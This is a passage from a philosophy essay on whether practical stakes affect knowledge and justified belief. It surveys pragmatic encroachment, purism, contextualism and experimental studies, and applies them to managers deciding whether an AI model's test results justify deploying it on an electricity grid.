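Worsnip's argument therefore gives complacent people less support than it first seems to. Even if anyone who counts the risks must also count the benefits of optimism, those benefits are rarely large enough to outweigh a catastrophe.

### Do high stakes make it harder to believe that a system is unsafe?

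A false alarm can be expensive too. Suppose the grid model has been running the grid for a year and the company has dismantled the old control system. An engineer finds a worrying pattern in the logs. The manager can leave the model alone, have engineers approve every command, or shut it down and accept months of power cuts. Approval would prevent 90% of the harm if the model is unsafe. These are the costs:

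| | If the model is safe | If the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $0 | $20 billion |
| Approve every command | $100 million | $2.1 billion |
| Shut it down | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |

Leaving the model alone is best if the risk that it is unsafe is below about 0.56%. Shutting it down is best if the risk is above 90%. In between, she should have the engineers approve every command. Under Fantl and McGrath's condition, she therefore needs a credence above about 0.994 to be justified in believing that the model is safe, and above 0.9 to be justified in believing that it is unsafe. If she puts the risk at 30%, she should believe neither.

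High stakes make it harder to justify believing a system is unsafe when treating a safe system as unsafe would do serious harm. Such harm is most likely when people already depend on the system. The company could reduce the evidence it needs to believe the system is unsafe by keeping its old control system ready. If that cut the cost of a shutdown to $1.1 billion, shutting the model down would be best at any risk above 50%.

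If a shutdown cost only $300 million, it would be the best choice at any risk above 10%. A manager who put the risk at 11% should then shut the model down, but she shouldn't believe that it is unsafe, since she thinks it is 89% likely to be safe.

Opposite beliefs can therefore need different amounts of evidence. Salari and Azadegan (2026) discuss a similar asymmetry in religion. If a person who wrongly rejects God would lose eternal life, then knowing that God exists may require weaker support than knowing that he doesn't. For AI, which belief needs more evidence depends on the decision. A mistaken belief that a new model is unsafe may cause only a short delay, while the same mistake about a model that runs a hospital's life-support machines could kill patients. Price's heavier burden of proof for people who dismiss a catastrophe doesn't change this, because people can take a danger seriously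 without believing that it is real.

The belief that nobody can solve alignment also carries high stakes. If it is true, people should stop trying to build superintelligence, but if it is false, researchers who act on it may abandon work that could have prevented a catastrophe. The practical case for optimism therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that researchers should have strong evidence before declaring the problem hopeless. Those who lack that evidence can keep working without believing they will succeed.

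Alarm can have benefits too. A campaigner might win more support for safety rules by convincing people that a model will cause a disaster. That support, like the manager's bonus, isn't evidence about the model. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 3% can report that figure.

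## Do stakes change what one knows, or only what one should do?

Philosophers on both sides agree that the worried passenger should ask more questions and that the relaxed passenger can simply board. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment conclude that only the relaxed passenger knows where the train stops. Their critics think something else explains the difference.

We can compare the explanations using the narrow proposition that the two managers considered at the start: the model will behave, meaning that over the coming year it will do nothing harmful that its operators have not authorised. Suppose this is true, and the tests, which covered email and the grid equally well, support a credence of 0.97 in it. The first manager needs a credence of only 0.8 to use the model for email, while the second needs 0.9975 to connect it to the grid. Does only the first manager know that the model will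 behave?

### Responsible belief

Foley's distinction between responsible and epistemically rational belief gives purists a simple answer. The second manager's belief would be just as rational as the first's, but she would be irresponsible to settle for it without more tests. People often separate these two judgments. A doctor who glances at a rash may draw the conclusion that a glance supports and still be at fault for not looking longer. When we say the second manager doesn't know the model will behave, we may only be criticizing her for not checking enough.

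This explains the intuition, but Fantl and McGrath's main argument doesn't depend on it. If the second manager knows the model will behave, she can work out that connecting it now would turn out better than testing it for another two months. A purist who follows Foley has to say that she knows this and should run the tests anyway.

### Acting against one's own judgment

Fritz, in *Akrasia and Epistemic Impurism*, argues that purists are then recommending something close to akrasia, a paradigm of irrationality in which you fail to do what you yourself believe you ought to do. In his example, Naomi leaves work with a package of medical supplies that her boss has asked her to post. She is rightly 95% confident that it contains cough suppressant, which nobody needs soon. But there is a 5% chance that it contains medicine and that five people will die unless she posts it today. The queue at the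 post office is long, and waiting would make her late for a dinner party that she promised to reach on time. The package does in fact contain cough suppressant, but she has no way to find that out.

Fritz distinguishes two senses of "ought". Naomi ought to go straight to the party given all the facts, but she ought to wait in the queue given her evidence, because otherwise five people might die.

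Suppose a credence of 0.95 is normally enough to make it rational to believe something about what you are carrying. A purist then has to say that Naomi should believe the package contains cough suppressant, and should therefore also believe that, given all the facts, she ought to be on her way to the party, even though she should stay in the queue. Defenders of encroachment can avoid this by saying that the danger to the five people raises the standard for belief, so she doesn't have to believe either thing. Purists can't appeal to the danger, because it has no bearing on what is in the package. They could say that 0.95 is too low for belief, but Fritz can recreate the problem by changing the example so that Naomi's credence is higher and more lives are at risk.

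Acting against a belief of this kind can be rational. Fritz discusses a well-known case in which ten miners are stuck in one of two shafts that are about to flood, and you don't know which. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would kill all ten, and blocking neither would kill one. You are sure that, given all the facts, you ought to block one of the shafts, yet you should block neither. Naomi's case is different because she has a definite belief about exactly what she ought to do, whereas you have no idea which shaft to block.

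A purist could answer that Naomi is following a different belief, that she ought to wait given the risk, and that anyone who isn't certain should hedge. Fritz compares her with Wayne, who believes he ought to go to the gym but stays home watching television out of laziness. Wayne isn't certain either, but he is still akratic. Fritz agrees that Naomi should hedge, but points out that she could do so while keeping her belief or while suspending it. Fritz thinks that, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory that doesn't require people to act against their beliefs about what is best.

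The comparison with Wayne may help purists more than Fritz allows, because Wayne has no good reason to stay at home, while Naomi has an excellent reason to wait. The second manager could sensibly tell her board, "Connecting the model now would probably turn out best, but I want to test it first." This sounds strange only if she drops the "probably". Fritz accepts that other considerations could outweigh the problem for purism, such as the appeal of a theory on which a change in the stakes doesn't change what it is rational to believe.

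### Can high stakes defeat a reason?

McGrath (2016), in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, looks for a compromise that purists could accept. Perhaps whatever people know is good enough to be a reason for acting, but high stakes can defeat that reason. The worried passenger would know that the train stops in Foxboro, and this would be a reason to board. But the risk that it doesn't stop would keep that reason from justifying her boarding.

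One consideration can defeat another in several ways, and McGrath checks whether any of them fits the passenger:

| How it defeats a reason | Example | Does it fit the passenger? |
|---|---|---|
| It outweighs the reason | You promised to return a book, but someone else has a much better use for it | No. It makes no sense to ask whether the fact that the train will stop matters more than the risk that it won't. |
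| It cancels the reason | You promised to return a book, but the owner releases you from the promise | No. What she knows would not be a reason at all, so the compromise would fail. |
| It weakens the reason | Someone needs money, but he knowingly got himself into trouble | No. The fact that the train stops in Foxboro is as good a reason to board as ever. |
| It is a reason not to act on the reason | An officer sees good reasons not to seize a van, but has orders to seize it | Perhaps |

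The last idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The officer can sensibly think, "I have conclusive reason to leave this van alone, but it isn't my place to act on it." But McGrath finds it absurd for the passenger to think that she has conclusive reason to board but can't act on it because she might be wrong.

A manager could be in the officer's position if her company forbade anyone to connect a model before an outside review. She might say, "I know it will behave, but the rules don't let me act on that." Her statement makes sense because of the rule, and it would make as much sense if the rule covered a model that only drafts emails. So it doesn't show that high stakes alone can make it wrong to act on what one knows.

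McGrath also considers a proposal that resembles Foley's, based on work by the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. On this view, people who habitually double-check when a lot is at stake generally do better than people who don't. The passenger might still be justified in boarding at once, though someone with good habits would check first. But then she would be justified in boarding no matter how much she stood to lose, which conflicts with the ordinary idea that a small risk of a terrible outcome can make an action unjustified. She could also tell herself that the train stops in Foxboro, that she would do better to board now, and that she is going to ask around anyway and get a worse result. McGrath thinks most people in her place would feel the need to hedge.

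Purists can still deny that people may always use what they know as a reason. McGrath replies that high stakes would then have to cancel the reason, and they don't seem to. A cancelled reason leaves nothing to regret, as when someone keeps a book after its owner releases him from his promise to return it. But the passenger does have something to regret if she stays on the platform and the train stops in Foxboro. McGrath claims only that purists haven't yet found a convincing way to block the argument, not that this proves encroachment.

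### Does the worried passenger still believe it?

High stakes might instead affect whether someone believes a proposition at all. Dorit Ganson argues in *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* (2008) that a person believes something outright only if she is confident enough in it to be willing to act as if it is true in her circumstances. Brian Weatherson once defended a similar view.

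The evidence supports a credence of 0.97 for both managers. The first manager is willing to rely on the model at 0.97, so his credence counts as outright belief, and his evidence supports that belief. The second manager isn't willing to connect the model to the grid at 0.97, so she doesn't believe that it will behave. Because knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know that it will behave either. To believe it, she would have to raise her credence above 0.9975, which her evidence doesn't support.

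Ganson accepts that stakes can affect which outright beliefs are justified, but mostly because stakes affect what it takes to have an outright belief. The right credence still depends only on the evidence. This fits how worried people behave. Someone who starts to imagine a blackout often stops taking the model's good behaviour for granted before considering whether she is justified in doing so.

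Ganson's view works less well for reckless people. Suppose another manager has the same credence of 0.97 but would happily connect the model to the grid. Her credence matches her evidence and she is willing to act on it, so she seems to have a justified belief that a more careful manager lacks. Ganson's defenders could say that she counts as believing the model will behave only if it would be reasonable to act on her credence. But then she doesn't believe it, even though she says she does, plans around it and has stopped reading the logs.

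Cases in which people don't know what is at stake raise another difficulty. In Stanley's example, Hannah is unaware that a payment is due, so she is still willing to wait until Saturday. If Stanley is right that she doesn't know the bank will be open, the reason can't be that she doesn't believe it.

### Does "knows" change its meaning?

According to contextualism, how much evidence a person needs to count as "knowing" something depends on the conversation in which a speaker uses the word. "Knows" is somewhat like "tall" in this respect, since a boy can be tall for his class but short for a basketball team.

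*Epistemic Pragmatism* (Comesaña 2013) compares the theories by what each implies about the same sentence in different conversations. Suppose people discuss the managers over lunch, where nothing depends on what they say, and then at a public hearing about the safety of the grid. In this table, "he" is the first manager and "she" the second, and the question is whether each knows that the model will behave.

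| | "He knows", at lunch | "She knows", at lunch | "He knows", at the hearing | "She knows", at the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purism | True | True | True | True |
| Contextualism | True | True | False | False |
| Encroachment | True | False | True | False |

The first row assumes that 0.97 is enough for knowledge. A stricter purist would mark all four statements false.

Keith DeRose, a leading contextualist, thinks the best evidence for contextualism is that ordinary speakers claim knowledge in some conversations and deny it in others. Contextualism also accounts well for Hannah's phone call to Bill, because it implies that her own high stakes make her right to say he doesn't know.

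Contextualism does less well when the speaker has nothing at stake but the person being discussed does, as with Jill's remark about Hannah. It implies that the people at lunch can truly say that the second manager knows the model will behave, even though she is deciding whether to connect it to the grid. DeRose answers that speakers sometimes have to adopt the standards of the person they are talking about. If the people at lunch are discussing what she should do, they should use standards that suit her decision. That is reasonable, but it makes contextualism hard to distinguish from encroachment when people discuss knowledge in order to decide what someone should do, which is usually why they discuss the safety of an AI system.

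### Where is the threshold?

Encroachment may not solve the threshold problem, which is to say how much evidence is enough for knowledge and why slightly less would not be. Purists face this problem, and encroachment seems to offer an answer, because the threshold could be the point at which someone's remaining doubt stops affecting what she should do. But *Pragmatic Encroachment and the Threshold Problem* (2023) explains the philosopher Jessica Brown's argument that the problem is still hard for defenders of encroachment.

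Defenders of encroachment need a minimum credence for knowledge that doesn't depend on the decision at hand. Suppose the stakes are low, and a bad email would harm the first manager exactly as much as a good one would help him. He should then use the model whenever his credence is above 0.5, but nobody thinks that 0.51 is enough for knowledge. Like purists, defenders of encroachment have to explain why the minimum lies where it does.

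Brown also raises the case of a person who faces several decisions at once. Suppose one manager is responsible for both email and the grid. If her most demanding decision sets the standard, she doesn't know that the model will behave even while she is dealing with email. If each decision sets its own standard, she seems to both know it and not know it. Michael Hannon has tried to answer Brown, but *Pragmatic Encroachment and the Threshold Problem* finds serious difficulties in his answer and proposes a different one.

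### Can encroachment stay moderate?

Fantl and McGrath hold a moderate view, on which stakes affect how much evidence someone needs but not how much she has. Comesaña argues that their own principle about knowledge and action leads to an extreme view, on which stakes affect how much evidence she has as well. Here is the argument, applied to the managers:

1. If the second manager knows that the model will behave, it is rational for her to act as if it will.
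2. It isn't rational for her to act as if it will, and she has evidence of this because she can see what a mistake would cost.
3. So she has evidence that she doesn't know that the model will behave.
4. If two people are otherwise alike in their evidence, but only one has evidence that she doesn't know a proposition, that person has less evidence for the proposition.
5. So she has less evidence than the first manager that the model will behave.

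Comesaña supports line 4 with ordinary cases. If you learn that scientists know there is life outside the solar system, you gain evidence that there is. Similarly, if a trustworthy friend tells you that you wouldn't know something even if it were true, you should become less confident in it.

The conclusion contradicts the assumption that the managers have the same evidence, and it also has strange consequences. Comesaña imagines that the chief of a train station tosses a fair coin to decide whether the train will stop in Foxboro. On the extreme view, a passenger who cares a great deal about the stop and one who doesn't care would have different evidence about how the coin landed. In the grid case, the prospect of a blackout would itself reduce the evidence that the model will behave, so an assessor would have to lower her credence below 0.97 because of how bad a failure would be.

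Defenders of the moderate view can attack line 4, because the second manager's only evidence that she doesn't know is the size of the possible blackout, which isn't evidence about the model. Comesaña replies that people can often sense that they don't know something without knowing why, and that this should make them less confident. But he grants that someone who did understand why should not end up with weaker evidence. This would apply to a manager who understands encroachment, so she could keep her credence at 0.97.

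Comesaña adds that, on the moderate view, she could have more evidence that the model will behave than that she knows it will. This seems tolerable, since a proposition is always at least as probable as the claim that someone knows it. He himself suggests that we could give up the principle in line 1. Perhaps she knows that connecting the model would be best but isn't sure of it, and so has good reason to keep testing.

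Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, accepts something close to the extreme view. He describes Parveen, who is surprised to see her friend Rahul across a restaurant. Normally, the fact that Rahul is there would be part of her evidence. She then plays a game in which she can win $50 by picking one of two sentences and correctly judging whether it is true. The sentences are "Two plus two equals four" and "Rahul is in this restaurant". The first is clearly the safer choice. But if Rahul's presence were part of her evidence, the second would be just as safe. Weatherson concludes that it isn't part of her evidence while she is playing.

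If he is right, even which basic facts count as evidence in a safety case could depend on the decision. Someone planning to use the model for email might have "The model issued no harmful commands" as evidence, while someone planning to use it on the grid might have only "The monitoring system recorded no harmful commands". A purist could say that both people had only the second fact as evidence.

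### Permission to believe or not

Quanbeck and Worsnip think that knowledge and epistemic justification depend on the evidence, not on the stakes. In their example, two Manchester City fans, Liam and Noel, both give their team a 90% chance of beating Norwich City. Liam believes outright that it will win, while Noel, who worries more about being wrong, suspends judgment. Quanbeck and Worsnip think that neither makes an epistemic mistake, and that practical considerations can settle which attitude a person should have when the evidence permits both. If a probability of 0.97 permits both, the second manager could be epistemically justified in believing that the model will behave, but with the grid at stake she should set her personal threshold for belief above 0.97 and suspend judgment.

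### What people say when the stakes rise

Defenders of encroachment and contextualists both appeal to what people ordinarily say about knowledge, so researchers have run experiments to find out what people say. *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov 2025) reviews these experiments and reports two new ones.

In the simplest design, participants read a story with either low or high stakes, with the same evidence in both versions, and judge whether the character knows something. Three 2010 studies (Buckwalter; Feltz and Zarpentine; May and colleagues) found no effect of stakes, but Sripada and Stanley found one in 2012. When Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) repeated Sripada and Stanley's experiment, they found no effect in the pairs of stories that had originally shown one, but did find one in a pair that had not. They concluded that effects in this design are small and hard to find. In *Nothing at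 Stake in Knowledge* (2019), Rose and colleagues tested people from different cultures, mostly found no effect, and concluded that philosophers should take purism seriously.

Such experiments can mislead in both directions. A weak description of what is at stake could hide a real effect. Participants may also assume that a character with more to lose has checked more carefully, in which case they aren't judging the same evidence in the high-stakes and low-stakes versions. Turri found that people tend to agree with whatever characters say about their own knowledge, even when the stakes don't change.

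Pinillos (2012) instead asked how much evidence a character would need. Participants read about Peter, a student about to hand in a paper, and said how many times he has to proofread it before he knows that it contains no typos. They gave higher numbers when Peter had more to lose, and Francis and colleagues found similar effects in 2019. But participants could have taken the question to be about how often Peter ought to check. Porter, Barr and colleagues found in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* that people's views about how much evidence knowledge requires don't match the way they actually attribute knowledge.

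Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, tried asking people whether they would take a claim back. Participants imagined telling someone, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", because they had been there a few weeks before. One group then learned nothing relevant, another learned that a lot depended on the bank being open, and a third received evidence that it might be closed. Dinges and Zakkou ran a similar experiment about typos. These are the percentages of people who took back their claim to know:

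| | Nothing new | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Typos | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |

Shurakov repeated the bank experiment with 600 participants in six equal groups. Half considered a claim about their own knowledge, and half considered a claim that their colleague Peter knew the bank would be open. Higher stakes made people more likely to take back whichever claim they considered. Some participants might never have agreed with the original claim, so Shurakov ran a second experiment that also asked them whether the person knew, and the effect remained.

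The result about Peter is awkward for Stanley's view that only Peter's stakes affect what Peter knows. Shurakov thinks it fits contextualism better, because the person making the claim is the one who learns that a lot is at stake. Grimm's version of encroachment could probably explain it too, since Grimm holds that the stakes of other people who might rely on Peter also affect what Peter knows.

These experiments are good evidence that stakes can affect what people say, but 52% of participants stood by their claim about the bank after learning that the stakes were higher, and 76% stood by their claim about the typos. Far more participants gave up their claims when they learned of contrary evidence.

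It is also unclear why people take a claim back. They may think it was false, but they may also have lost confidence in it or not want to encourage anyone to rely on it. Purists can accept the last two explanations. Even if everyone agreed that the worried passenger doesn't know, they could all be wrong. The experiments matter most to arguments that rest on intuitions about pairs of cases, and less to Fritz's argument, which starts from the irrationality of acting against one's own judgment.

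### What the dispute changes for a safety claim

Whichever view is right, the second manager should not connect the model at a credence of 0.97 when she needs 0.9975 and can still test it. The model does in fact behave, and the evidence is the same throughout. The views disagree about whether an assessor says something false by telling the board "We know the model will behave", and whether a manager who knew this when she used the model for email still knows it when she decides about the grid.

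| | The assessor's statement to the board | The manager who turns from email to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Purism | True if 0.97 is enough for knowledge, but it may mislead the board | Still knows |
| Encroachment | False | No longer knows |
| Contextualism | False in that meeting | Can no longer truly say "I know" |
| Ganson's view | False if she isn't willing to rely on the model | No longer knows if she stops believing |
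| Quanbeck and Worsnip's view | Can be true if she believes it | Can still know, but ought to suspend judgment |

The first disagreement affects how people should judge the assessor. Suppose the company connects the model relying on her report, the model behaves all year, and an auditor reviews the report. A purist might say that everything in the report was true and that her only fault was encouraging the board to take too great a risk. A defender of encroachment would add that she claimed knowledge she didn't have. If the company requires staff to correct false statements in safety reports, the two would disagree about whether she has to correct that claim.

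The second disagreement is narrower than it may seem. Since a safety claim names a specific use, even a purist can say that someone knows the model is safe for email but doesn't know it is safe for the grid. The views disagree only when the stakes change but the claim and the evidence stay the same, as with the narrow claim that the model will behave.

In those cases, a defender of encroachment has to accept that "we know" can stop being true. A testing firm that wrote it about email would need to re-examine the finding before applying it to the grid, even if nobody had learned anything new about the model. The change can also go the other way, as when the directors cancel the grid project. Hirvelä argues that, if encroachment is true, a change in practical factors alone can make an unjustified belief justified.

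A purist can let the old finding stand but should warn people not to infer too much from it. If a credence of 0.97 is enough for knowledge at any stakes, the board can't infer from "we know" that the evidence is good enough for the grid. Defenders of encroachment think the board can infer this, but only if it knows which decision the assessor had in mind. Both sides therefore have reason to want a safety report to state the credence and the decision the report is meant to support.
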